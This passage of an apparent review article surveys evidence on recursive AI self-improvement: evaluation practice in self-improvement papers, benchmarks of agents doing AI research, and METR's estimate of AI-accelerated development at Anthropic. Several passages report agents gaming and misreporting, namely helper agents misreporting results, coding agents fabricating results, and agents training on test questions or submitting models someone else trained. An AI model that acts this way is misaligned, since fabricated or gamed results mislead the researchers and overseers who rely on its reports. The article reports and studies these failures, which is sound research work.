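The researchers' own process did better in 22 of the 23 comparisons, and the remaining one, STOP, had mixed results. Adaptive improvers may usually be better than fixed ones, but researchers may also be less likely to publish comparisons that go against their method. These explanations can't be distinguished from the counts alone. AIDE² is a useful exception because its researchers published an inconclusive swap test and did not claim to have produced a better improver.

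### Do the counts judge the field fairly?

A search for a phrase misses similar work under other names, including AlphaEvolve and the Darwin Gödel Machine. It also favors recent papers, since 106 of the 173 preprints appeared after August 2026. Chen and colleagues therefore applied the same coding to 20 works that Wu and colleagues had chosen as representative, from STaR to *Hyperagents*. The original search had found only two of these. The rates in the two sets are broadly similar, but a selected list can't show what is typical of self-improvement research. The only swap test among the 20 works is STOP's, which the census had already counted.

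The phrase is a more defensible criterion for judging whether researchers who say "recursive" support their claims. Even so, the table shouldn't be read as a list of failures, because 36 of the 90 studies claim nothing stronger than a better product, and that claim doesn't require reruns or a swap test. Chen and colleagues therefore present the rates for reruns and matched budgets as measures of recommended practice.

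Of the studies, 73% report a single run or don't give the number of runs. Expense explains many of the missing reruns, but it doesn't make a single run more informative. A second run of the Darwin Gödel Machine on SWE-bench, for example, would have cost about another $22,000.

Limited compute is a weaker explanation for the missing swap tests, because 16 of the 26 studies claiming a better improver included a different comparison. Even with repeats, a swap test need not use more compute than a frozen-improver control, because each improver can work for a single round instead of a full run. Swap tests therefore seem to be missing mainly because researchers chose other experiments.

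The census measures how much of the evidence readers can check, not how many self-improvement loops work. Researchers may have run controls that they didn't report, and an improver can be better even if nobody tested it properly. The census also counts reported tests regardless of their results, so some of those tests may have failed.

Research practice may be improving. The share of studies that tested on untouched tasks rose from 46% among the 26 posted before September 2026 to 66% among the 64 posted since. The share with audited reruns rose from 15% to 25%, and the share with matched budgets from 27% to 41%. None of these differences is statistically significant. For tests on untouched tasks, the 95% interval for the change runs from a fall of 3 percentage points to a rise of 40, so the data fit both no change and a large improvement.

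Some new work also specifies more exact controls. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* describes a control that keeps the improver but withholds the knowledge it gained from earlier repairs. If the improver then does worse, that knowledge was helping. Swapping one whole improver for another could not isolate the effect of that knowledge.

### What the broader surveys conclude

Other surveys cover far more research but examine each study less closely. The largest, *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* by Chen, Wang and Qu, maps 1,250 papers: 393 on changes made while a system is in use, 340 on training, 318 on judges and tests, 139 on automated research, and 60 on theory, limits and safety.

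Chen, Wang and Qu conclude that improvement against a fixed outside standard has succeeded as engineering and is already used in industry. Systems that also rewrite their own standards are still limited by their need for outside information, by the tendency of closed loops to degrade, and possibly by computing power. In their reading, researchers have largely stopped trying to make models correct their reasoning without outside feedback, after experiments showed that this could make answers worse. Nearly all new self-correction systems instead use an outside signal, such as the results of running a program or retrieved documents.

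Even when revision improves a text, it may not improve the most important quality. In one study in the map, nine language models revised literary translations in seven language pairs. The revisions mainly improved fluency, style and terminology, with smaller and less consistent gains in faithfulness to the original.

Chen, Wang and Qu's map of the research shows where researchers are active better than it shows what works. They started with 871 papers from seven groups of searches, then added 379 on subjects those searches had missed, including judges and tests. The number of papers on judges and tests therefore partly reflects their choice to look for them. They sorted papers by keywords in titles and abstracts, and one person corrected the results. They estimate that about 54 of the added papers are peripheral to the subject. They did not record whether each study held out its test tasks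 or repeated its runs, so their conclusions rest on the works they discuss in detail, not on a count across all 1,250. The map also leaves out unpublished work inside companies.

Wu and colleagues' survey of the same name, *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, looks more directly at evidence. It concludes that systems can sometimes improve how they produce later changes, but that improvement does not reliably accelerate. This agrees with the few existing swap tests. However, Wu and colleagues describe the test protocols of only eight selected works and don't claim to know how common good protocols are. When the census team coded the same eight works on test separation, improver tests and budgets, their answers matched the survey's descriptions in 20 of 24 cases.

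According to Chen and colleagues, a 2026 survey by Ye, Zhang, Wang and Miao distinguishes between refinement of a single task, lasting self-improvement, and recursive self-improvement. Ye and colleagues call for independent evaluation and full reporting of costs. They assess the evidence qualitatively, so their survey gives no rate to compare with the census.

In *AI4AI Survey* (2026), Kai Wu and colleagues draw on hundreds of studies and describe a "composition gap". Systems that do well at separate parts of the work, such as coding or running experiments, rarely combine them into a reliable process from idea to tested improvement. People still set most of the goals and decide what counts as progress. Wu and colleagues find limited evidence that gains persist or compound. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) adds that early gains can reverse and that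 a model can lose knowledge while its behavior stays the same.

These surveys broadly agree, but their agreement is not independent confirmation because they draw on some of the same studies. For example, Chen, Wang and Qu include STaR, Self-Rewarding and the Darwin Gödel Machine in their map, and Hao Wu's team chose all three as representative works.

### A reporting standard

Chen and colleagues propose that a paper's reporting requirements should depend on what it claims. Every paper would state its claim, which tasks and graders the researchers used to choose changes, which they used for the audit, and how they picked the version they report. It would also give the number of candidates, the total cost and any repairs people made.

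Each of the five claims would then need its matching test. Researchers would also need to explain how the audit's grader relates to the development judge, choose in advance which rounds to audit, and report an inconclusive swap test as inconclusive. Other controls depend on the circumstances. For example, a null control is most useful when a loop has scored many candidates.

The standard also separates three budgets that papers often conflate: the resources used to run the finished system, to search for improvements, and to complete the whole project, including failed candidates and human work. An agent may perform better with the same running budget, but the improvement may still not be worth the resources spent on the search that produced it. Two loops given the same number of proposals have different search budgets if one uses far more tokens per proposal.

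For repeatability, the standard calls for at least two independent runs of the full loop or, if the researchers can afford only one, a claim limited to that run. Two runs are a low minimum, because a loop that produces a gain only half the time would still produce one in both runs a quarter of the time. Chen and colleagues therefore also ask researchers to state what they are estimating, such as the average gain or the chance of any gain, and how precisely.

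## How well do AI agents carry out AI research?

A self-improving system needs an improver that is good at AI research. Studies of complete improvement loops can't easily isolate this skill, so other experiments test it directly by giving agents research tasks, such as speeding up training code, writing training data or answering an open question. In nearly all of these experiments, the agent works on something other than itself. A good result suggests that the agent could be a useful improver, but doesn't show that it has become better at improving.

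The early tests quickly became outdated. RE-Bench compared agents with human experts on seven machine-learning engineering problems under time limits, according to an overview in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026). CORE-Bench tested whether an AI system could reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data. Systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024, and Anthropic reports that fifteen months later they had saturated the benchmark, meaning they scored close to the maximum. Systems have also saturated SWE-bench, the source of many tasks for self-editing agents.

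### Work with a fixed goal

Anthropic gives each new model the same code for training a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing fixed correctness checks. The model rewrites the code, times it and tries again. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. Anthropic estimates that a skilled human researcher would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

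The size of the speedup depends on how slow the starting code was, and Anthropic warns against reading it as a speedup of real training. Comparing the models with each other is more informative, because they all had the same task. The human estimate is the time a person needs to reach a 4x speedup, so it doesn't measure how much a person could speed up the code in a week.

Anthropic also had agents work on an open problem in AI safety, which is whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The project, published in April 2026, measured how much of the gap the agents could close between the weak model's own score and the strong model's score when it trains on correct answers. If those scores are 60% and 80%, a strong model that scores 70% with only the weak model's supervision has closed half of the gap.

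Two human researchers recovered about 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents recovered 97% in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing. They proposed the hypotheses and designed every experiment, while people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric. The agents had about ten times as many hours, since two people working full time for a week put in only about 80. Their result also did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models, so some of the gain may have been specific to the small models they used.

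### Writing training data

An agent that improves AI models also has to decide what they should learn. *RSIBench-Data* (Meng, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested this skill separately from the engineering of training. In each attempt, an agent studies a model's failures and writes training data. A fixed service then trains the model from its original weights and returns a score, which the agent can use to plan its next attempt. A run could last 16 hours and spend $500 on training.

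The July 2026 study compared four agents: Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5 in Anthropic's Claude Code harness, and GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Terra in OpenAI's Codex harness. Each agent trained Qwen3.5-35B-A3B-Base once for each of six benchmarks. The study did not compare the agents with humans.

| Benchmark | Untrained model | Lowest of the four agents | Highest of the four agents |
|---|---|---|---|
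| SWE-bench Verified | 12.0% | 33.0% | 46.0% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 7.0% | 5.0% | 22.0% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 0.0% | 1.0% | 9.0% |
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 61.0% | 52.0% | 65.0% |
| AIME 2026 (mathematics) | 30.0% | 33.3% | 53.3% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 1.1% | 5.6% | 20.2% |

The submitted model beat the untrained one in 20 of the 24 runs. Some of the gain may have come from imitating a stronger model, because the agents could use Opus 4.8 to generate example solutions. The agents also chose which model to submit using the same benchmark tasks that produced the final scores, so those scores are not an independent check.

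The agents were less reliable at learning from feedback. A later attempt beat the first in 14 of the 24 runs. In 23 runs, the agent continued after reaching its best score. The final attempt scored lower than the best in 18 of those runs (78%) and matched it in the other five.

The 78.26% figure is less bad than it sounds, because no attempt after the best one can score higher, so each of those runs had to end with a lower score or a tie. The agents could also still submit their best model instead of their last. A more informative result is that only one run in 24 ended with a new best score. A typical run had four or five attempts, so if scores came in random order, the last attempt would be the best in about five or six of the 24 runs. Agents may tend to stop after a failure, which would lower the number of runs that end with a new best, but steady learning from feedback should have raised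 it.

In a separate run that was closer to self-improvement, Kimi K2.6 wrote training data for another copy of itself. It made seven attempts with a budget of 20 hours and $2,000. The best resulting model scored 22% on 100 SWE-bench Pro tasks, while the original scored 33%. Its training used one short example and barely changed the weights, so it should have performed about as well as the original. Chance or a difference in how the researchers ran the two models may therefore explain part of the gap.

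### Redesigning training algorithms

Unlike new data, which helps the model that trains on it, a better training algorithm can help every later model. In *AI4AI-Bench*, Chi, Li and colleagues (2026) gave agents ten research repositories, each with a different kind of algorithm for training, combining or compressing models. An agent had four hours on one B300 GPU, a current AI chip, to improve each algorithm, and could check its ideas against an approximate measure that took little compute. The researchers then ran the finished code from scratch for up to 12 hours and scored the resulting model with an evaluator that the agent couldn't access.

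Each result was converted to a scale on which 0 represents a model that has learned nothing, 0.1 represents the repository's original algorithm, and 1 represents the best possible value of the measure. In August 2026, six models in 29 configurations averaged 0.166. Claude Opus 5 did best, averaging 0.250. Of the 290 attempts, 124 scored below the original algorithm.

Chi and colleagues did not test any experts, so a score of 0.25 does not mean that the agent was a quarter as good as an expert. A score of 1 is also unreachable on some tasks. On one of them, it would require a language model to predict every word of ordinary text with certainty. The comparison with the original algorithm is easier to interpret, and the gains over it were uneven. On five of the ten tasks, Opus 5's average was between 0.10 and 0.13, so it barely improved on the original algorithm.

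Chi and colleagues also used a language model to classify what each submission changed. Of the 263 with a classifiable change, 141 altered only how training ran, for example its length or learning rate. The other 122 changed how the model learns, for example by using a different loss function. These averaged 0.226, compared with 0.126 for the rest. Stronger agents made such changes more often, so the difference may partly reflect the agents' ability. The share of submissions with such changes also rose with the agents' reasoning effort, from 8% at the lowest setting to 64% at the highest.

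Some of the largest gains would be hard to reuse on other tasks. Five configurations got a perfect score on a board puzzle whose original code used reinforcement learning. They generated many boards, worked out the best move at each step and trained the model to copy those moves. This works well for the puzzle, but it needs a program that can find the best moves, and most tasks have no such program.

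### Learning from earlier work

A self-improving agent also needs to benefit from what it retains. *PAST-Bench* (Xue, Ding and colleagues, 2026) tested this with personal assistants instead of AI researchers, using 204 short episodes in 26 scenarios. In the early episodes of a scenario, the agent may learn a user's preference, work out a procedure or receive a correction. It then does later tasks twice, once with access to what it saved and once without, using the same prompts, tools and grader.

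In results from August 2026, Xue and colleagues found that access to saved experience raised each of the seven tested models' average scores by between 0.13 and 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1. GPT-5.4 gained the most, rising from 0.51 to 0.75. Remembered facts helped more (gains of 0.23 to 0.37) than saved procedures (0.03 to 0.19), though procedures are probably closer to what research requires. The effect also depended on the harness, as MiniMax-M2.7 gained in three existing harnesses but lost 0.08 in a fourth. The study did not compare agents with people.

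### Choosing which experiments to run

An agent that writes code quickly can make up for poor ideas by trying many of them. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026) tests a model's research ideas separately from its coding. The model under test proposes experiments and interprets the results, but can't write or run the experiment code. A second agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, does the coding. The eight tasks cover areas such as choosing pretraining data and making models resist adversarial prompts. Jaffe and Sherburn keep the details secret so that models can't learn the tasks in training. A run ends after 40 hours of computing on one H100 GPU or 120 hours in total, whichever comes first.

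Twenty-four human experts attempted the tasks, with at least two on each. The experts had the same budgets and coding agent, but could not use AI to design or interpret experiments. The best expert attempt on each task served as the baseline. Each model made six attempts per task.

The main measure is the compute multiplier. If the expert needed 40 GPU hours to reach a final score and the model reached it in 20, the multiplier is 2. If the model never reaches the expert's score, the multiplier is instead based on how much sooner the expert reached the model's final score. Jaffe and Sherburn take the geometric mean of the multipliers, so a model that is twice as efficient as the expert on one task and half as efficient on another gets an average of 1.

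| Model | Compute multiplier | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 0.07 | 0.03–0.14 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.84 | 0.45–1.78 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.68 | 0.76–3.81 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.30 | 1.15–4.37 |

Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 each refused one task, so their figures cover seven. The multiplier of 2.3 is an average and doesn't mean that Opus 5.5 beat the best expert on every task. Multipliers often differed between tasks by a factor of ten or more, which is why the intervals are wide. Opus 5.5's runs cost $282 on average, including the coding agent and computing, while the experts' runs cost $9,123, including their pay.

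The compute multiplier of the leading models, which reflects how quickly they reach a given result, has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. Their final scores relative to the expert's have doubled every 14.6 months throughout.

Jaffe and Sherburn used a language model to classify 540 final submissions from 18 models, and none contained a major component that was missing from the published literature. The same was true of the experts' submissions, 72% of which combined published methods. These tasks seem to reward choosing and combining known methods well, so they can't show whether the models or the experts could invent a new one.

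The experts were better than Fable 5.1 at judging whether a result was real. In the strongest human runs Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the expert first measured how much scores varied between repeated runs, then ignored any single improvement smaller than that variation. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed, which makes it easier to mistake luck for progress, as in improvement loops that keep the highest score.

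Anthropic tested a similar kind of judgment using 129 moments, in sessions from January to March 2026, when one of its researchers working with Claude had gone in an unproductive direction. It showed various models the session up to that point and asked what they would do next. A separate Claude model, which could see how the session ended, rated Claude Opus 4.5's suggestion better than the human's 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview's better 64% of the time.

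These were moments when the human's choice could have been better. For 127 other moments, when the human had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. The first result therefore shows progress from one model to the next, but not that Mythos Preview generally makes better decisions than researchers.

### Answering open research questions

Kirgis and colleagues tested agents on questions that have no score to optimize. They took a central question from each of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026, a leading AI conference. An agent had to write its own paper answering the question, and one of the original authors then reviewed it. In this setup, which they call a shadow evaluation, the agent can't look up the findings, and the reviewer has already spent months on the question.

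One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was about how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables of data is receiving data unlike what it was built for. For each question, Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, including a one-day extension, with $3,000 of API credit and additional GPU credit for experiments. It worked in OpenClaw, a general-purpose harness. The reviewers rejected both papers, giving them 2 and 1 out of 6.

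The agents did the engineering well. They surveyed the literature, repaired faulty GPU servers and ran hundreds of experiments. People stepped in mainly to fix a bug in the harness, extend the deadline and ask for a clearer rewrite. The reviewers also found the initial hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early ideas.

The problems began when those ideas failed in small tests. The agent on the persona project had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other agent rejected six ideas within 14 hours. It had about 110 hours left but never went back to look for a better approach, and its paper argued that no such detector could exist. The reviewer, Viet Nguyen, called this conclusion "a huge leap" from a few failed attempts.

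The agents could also call on AI reviewers, which found many of the flaws that the human reviewers later raised. But the agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of changing their approach. Both runs ended with more than half of the API credit unspent.

Kirgis and colleagues gave the second question to GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex to check whether the harness had caused the poor results. The agent found a more realistic dataset, but again ran experiments that were too small and contributed nothing new. It spent the whole $3,000 in just over two days, mostly before it began testing a solution at a larger scale.

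The rejections were not due to invented results. Some of the helper agents that Opus 4.8 directed misreported results, but the main agent caught all five cases that Kirgis and colleagues found. An earlier test, *MLR-Bench* (Hui Chen and colleagues, 2025), found that coding agents produced fabricated or invalid results in about 80% of cases. Some agents still cheat, however. In *PostTrainBench* (2026), which gave agents ten hours to train a small model, some trained it on the test questions or submitted a model that someone else had already trained.

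The reviewers knew that an AI system had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of the study's leaders are known for doubting that recursive self-improvement is imminent. The agents fell short of a conference standard, but no human attempted the same questions in six days, so the results don't show whether a human would have done better with the same budget.

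### How both results can hold

TasteVal's best result came from Opus 5.5, which is newer than the model in the shadow evaluations, Opus 4.8. This explains only part of the contrast, because Opus 4.8 also came close to the best experts at choosing experiments in TasteVal. Its multiplier of 0.84 was statistically indistinguishable from the experts' 1, yet it wrote two clearly rejected papers in the shadow evaluations. Opus 5.5 might write better papers, but Kirgis and colleagues did not test it.

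The form of the task is a more likely explanation. In TasteVal, people had already chosen the problem and defined success, and each completed submission returned a score, so a model could find out within hours that an idea was bad. In the shadow evaluations, the agent had to decide what evidence would answer the question and whether a failed experiment meant the idea was wrong or the experiment was too small, and it made these decisions badly.

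Jaffe and Sherburn found some evidence that having a score to work with matters. On four tasks, people still chose the problem, but the model had no validation data and wasn't told how success would be measured. Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With only four tasks, the drop was not statistically significant, and the model was compared with experts who had worked with the score.

The grading criteria also differed. A combination of known methods could earn full credit in TasteVal, while a conference reviewer also looks for originality and clear writing. The persona paper received 3 out of 4 for originality but only 1 out of 4 for clarity. Expert judgments of research also vary. Anthropic looked for cases where researchers agreed when it built a benchmark from 92 pairs of research proposals, but it estimates that other researchers would agree with the benchmark's labels only 77%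 of the time. Such disagreement is unlikely to have changed the outcome of the shadow evaluations, because neither paper was borderline.

Both studies are small. TasteVal has eight tasks, and its interval for Opus 5.5 includes both a slight advantage over the experts and a fourfold one. Two rejections are even weaker evidence of how often agents would succeed. Before the experiments, Kirgis and colleagues asked twelve collaborators how likely an agent's paper was to earn at least a weak accept, and the median answer was 30%. If each paper did have a 30% chance, and the two outcomes were independent, both would fail 49% of the time. The way the agents failed is stronger evidence than the number of failures, because similar problems appeared in all five runs, including two pilots and the run with GPT-5.6 Sol.

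## How much has AI sped up AI development inside companies?

An agent that does well on a research task may still do little to speed up AI development at the company that uses it, because developing a new model also takes hardware, data and many decisions that no benchmark covers. AI can multiply the amount of code engineers write without speeding up research as much, and the rate at which the company's models improve may rise even less. That rate matters most for recursive self-improvement, but most published figures measure something else, and nearly all of them come from Anthropic.

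### Code and self-estimates

*When AI builds itself*, Anthropic's June 2026 essay, reports the largest numbers. By then Claude was writing more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged into its codebase, as Tom's Hardware reported. A typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The typical estimate among 130 staff was that they produced four times as much with AI as without it.

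The 80% figure is a share, so it doesn't show how much the total amount of code has grown. The eightfold rise measures only code output, and Anthropic calls it "almost certainly an overstatement" of the true productivity gain. An agent may write fifty lines where a person would have written twenty, and the code may also be worse. In a small experiment on real software tasks, METR (2025) found that an agent's code often passed every test but very rarely passed manual review, though models have improved a great deal since then.

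Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculated what eight times as much code would imply for research if each line were as useful as before. All of Kwa's models put the gain in a researcher's output above 2, and one put it at 2.83. That is the result if research depends equally on code and on everything else a researcher does, in the form

research output = √(code × other work)

With eight times the code and the same amount of other work, output rises by √8, or 2.83.

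Kwa takes the eightfold rise in code as a sign that the rest of the work is not a strict bottleneck. If coding used to take half of a researcher's time, and every project needed code and other work in fixed proportions, even instant coding would at most double the number of projects and the amount of code. The eightfold rise could equally be a sign that the code has become wordier or less useful. If half of it were padding, the useful amount would have risen fourfold, and the formula would give 2. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's assumptions.

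Making researchers faster doesn't speed up a company's AI progress by the same factor. The essay *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that AI makes engineering 1.6 times as fast but overall AI progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast. Engineering is only one part of research labor, and research labor is one input to better algorithms, along with computing power for experiments. Better algorithms account for perhaps 60% to 80% of progress, and the rest comes from larger training runs and more data.

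The fourfold self-estimate is hard to take literally. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, explains in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* that the AI tools would have to be as valuable to Anthropic as having its technical staff work four times as fast without them, including in meetings and when thinking. Redwood considered a gain that large very unlikely. Staff may instead have been estimating how long their current tasks would take by hand. If someone uses AI to finish a four-hour task in one hour, but the task wasn't worth four hours of their time, they have saved much less than three hours.

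Self-estimates have also risen much faster than any measure of research. In November 2025, the median estimate among heavy users of Claude Opus 4.5 was 2x, according to a thread wunan shared on the forum LessWrong. By October 2026, the average in informal polls on Anthropic's Slack was about 12x, twice what staff had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026). The respondents and questions differed, so these figures aren't directly comparable.

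### A randomized trial and a disputed survey

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* found experimental evidence that developers can misjudge how much AI helps them. METR recruited 16 developers to do real tasks in software projects they knew well, and randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. The developers believed afterward that AI had made them 20% faster, but it had slowed them down by 19%.

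Newer data from METR (2026) suggest that the slowdown has ended and that later models speed developers up, but the same kind of trial has become unreliable. Many developers no longer want to work without AI, and if they withhold the tasks for which they most want it, the trial misses the cases where AI helps most. The gap between developers' estimates and the measured result in the earlier trial is still a reason to distrust self-estimates.

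In May 2026, METR (2026) applied this lesson to a risk report that Anthropic had published in February. The report discussed the risk that AI could speed up AI research faster than safety measures could keep up, and part of its argument relied on a survey of staff who used the models. METR concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk. It objected to the sample size and to how coarse the questions were and how Anthropic had framed them, and it cited its own research showing that such answers are badly calibrated. It also thought the argument overlooked the possibility that AI could accelerate research substantially well before automating all of it.

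The February report also relied on internal tests and monitoring, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. In its August *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic acknowledged that its most concrete task-based evaluations were starting to "saturate", as Benzinga (2026) reported. A saturated test can't show how much more a model could do, so it can't rule out a dangerous level of ability. Anthropic lowered its confidence accordingly. It still judged that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast as it would be without AI.

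The factor of two matters because Anthropic has made a commitment tied to the point where AI speeds up its research enough to fit two years of progress into one, as Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* By that threshold, Anthropic plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens inside its AI development.

Anthropic was less certain in a confidential version of the August report, which METR read and Brinsa (2026) describes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. The central estimate in that version was an acceleration factor just below 2. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true factor exceeded 2. From figures in the same document, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown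 calls, research group says* quotes METR as saying that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

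### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The best evidence so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on November 5. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from August 12 to October 29, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment but used free tokens from Anthropic, mostly to analyze data.

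*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a post by the blogger thezvi, reprints METR's list of what it could see. The list includes benchmark scores for unreleased models, the computing used for training, measures of algorithmic efficiency, headcount, spending on AI agents, counts of code, staff surveys, and internal documents about research that agents did on their own. METR also held about 15 interviews, but it did not try out the unreleased models itself.

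METR concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. It would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast. Most, but not all, of the METR staff on the project shared this view.

METR had not expected this answer, because it reasoned that research has diminishing returns and depends on growth in computing. A marked acceleration would therefore probably require a remarkable increase in some other input. *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran* ("AI development is advancing ever faster"), on uncutnews.ch, reproduces this reasoning in German.

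### The capability index

The main public evidence for the doubling is the AECI, Anthropic's version of an index designed by the research group Epoch AI. The index combines many benchmarks into one score. It puts models' ability and benchmarks' difficulty on the same scale, and assumes that a model's score on a benchmark rises along an S-shaped curve as its ability passes the benchmark's difficulty. A hard benchmark can then separate two models that both score nearly 100% on an easy one. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd guesses that Anthropic's version contains more coding and agent tasks than Epoch's, which depends more on mathematics at the high end.

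METR compared how fast Anthropic's index scores rose before and after October 2025. The later rate was 1.9 times the earlier one (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

METR's figure is higher than the rate of 1.7 given earlier in Anthropic's technical report on Claude Haiku 5.5 because it includes newer models that the company has not released, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* ("Anthropic has not put the brakes on AI", 2026). Three such models, which METR calls Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, finished training between July and October. Their scores make a lasting change in the pace of progress more likely. The scores of released models alone could also be explained by a single jump with Claude Mythos Preview, followed by a return to the old pace.

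Different analyses give quite different rates:

| Analysis | Rate since October 2025, relative to the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Haiku 5.5 report, without the newest internal models | 1.7 |
| METR's main analysis | 1.9 (interval 1.5–2.8) |
| METR's alternative analyses | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |

The interval of 1.5 to 2.8 covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the uncertainty from the choice of models or the assumed distribution of task difficulty. When METR varied the assumed distribution, the estimate ranged from 1.1, which is almost no acceleration, to 2.9. According to Brinsa, most of the alternative distributions fit the data about equally well.

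To see why the assumption can matter so much, suppose three hypothetical models, finished a year apart, score 50%, 73% and 95% on the same test. In percentage points, the gains are 23 and 22, so progress looks steady. An index built on S-shaped curves would typically use log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of successes to failures. On that scale the scores are 0, 1.0 and 2.9, and the second gain is almost twice the first. Using many benchmarks of different difficulty reduces such disagreements, but Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated, and the choice of scale matters most for scores near the top.

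The baseline is uncertain too. METR acknowledges that Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. If the normal rate was 20% higher than measured, an apparent acceleration of 1.9x shrinks to about 1.6x. The lower figure of 1.4x for all developers raises a similar doubt. It may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models, or because Anthropic tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than its competitors do.

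The pace had also changed before October 2025. Epoch AI had already found acceleration on three of four measures of AI capability, apparently because of reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. These models appeared partway through METR's baseline period, so the baseline averages slower and faster progress.

Even if measured perfectly, the AECI would cover only tasks that are easy to specify and grade. Agents do much better on such tasks than on open research questions, and METR is uncertain how far the acceleration extends to less well-defined work. But METR also saw evidence that the index has sometimes understated growth in real-world impact.

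### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

A company can improve its models faster without help from AI by scaling up its training runs more quickly. METR is confident that this did not cause the acceleration. Anthropic's training compute grew over time, but its growth did not speed up along with the scores.

Other explanations that don't involve AI remain, such as hiring, new data or a research breakthrough. METR thinks these probably played a large part in late 2025, and one Anthropic researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor. But a single breakthrough or burst of hiring less plausibly explains why progress was still fast a year later. METR guesses, with substantial uncertainty, that by October 2026 AI accounted for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%. Anthropic's staff did not agree on a figure.

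The share refers to the acceleration, not to all of Anthropic's progress. If the old rate was 1 and the current rate is 2, the increase is 1. An 80% share attributes 0.8 of that to AI and 0.2 to other causes, so without the added help of AI the company would be progressing at 1.2 times its old rate. AI then raises the rate from 1.2 to 2, which is a factor of 1.67. The same calculation for the other rates that METR considers plausible gives:

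| Current rate (old rate = 1) | Rate without AI's added help | Factor due to AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.06 | 1.23 |
| 2 | 1.20 | 1.67 |
| 3 | 1.40 | 2.14 |

The share matters as well. If AI caused only half of a doubling, its factor would be 1.33.

So when the rate of progress doubles, AI accounts for less than a doubling. But these factors measure only the help AI has added since the baseline period, when Anthropic's engineers were already using Claude. If AI had already made progress 20% faster then, its total effect would now be about 1.2 × 1.67, or 2. Whether Anthropic has passed its threshold therefore depends partly on whether one compares its progress with the historical rate or with the progress of an imagined company without AI. Ajeya Cotra of METR, whom thezvi quotes, thinks Anthropic has probably passed the threshold already.

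The interviews suggest how AI might produce a gain of this size. A researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more ideas. At present, AI mostly assists people. METR reports that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training by itself, though researchers described "signs of life" there. The polls in which staff reported a twelvefold gain are weak evidence of a company-wide speedup, because people answered them with minimal effort and a gain in personal productivity may not speed up the company by the same amount.

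None of this evidence comes from a controlled comparison, because Anthropic's staff, data, computing and research problems changed along with its models between the baseline period and October 2026. Comparisons between early and late rounds of an improvement loop have the same weakness. A swap test at this scale would need two similar research groups, one using last year's models and the other using this year's. METR had to rely instead on the timing of events and the accounts of people involved. Its finding is still the most direct sign so far that a whole laboratory has become better at improving AI because of the models it built.

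### What Anthropic withheld

Anthropic was allowed to redact anything not already public, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. The full assessment was about 100 pages long. According to Bot Mutiny, the missing parts include key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR could state its conclusions freely and indicate where they depended on withheld evidence, but it says much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

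Readers therefore can't check the 80% figure. They can examine the index more closely, but it is consistent with anything from a slight acceleration to almost a tripling. METR bases its confidence in a figure near 2 partly on evidence that outsiders can't assess, and it admits that the public has to rely on its judgment much more than is ideal.

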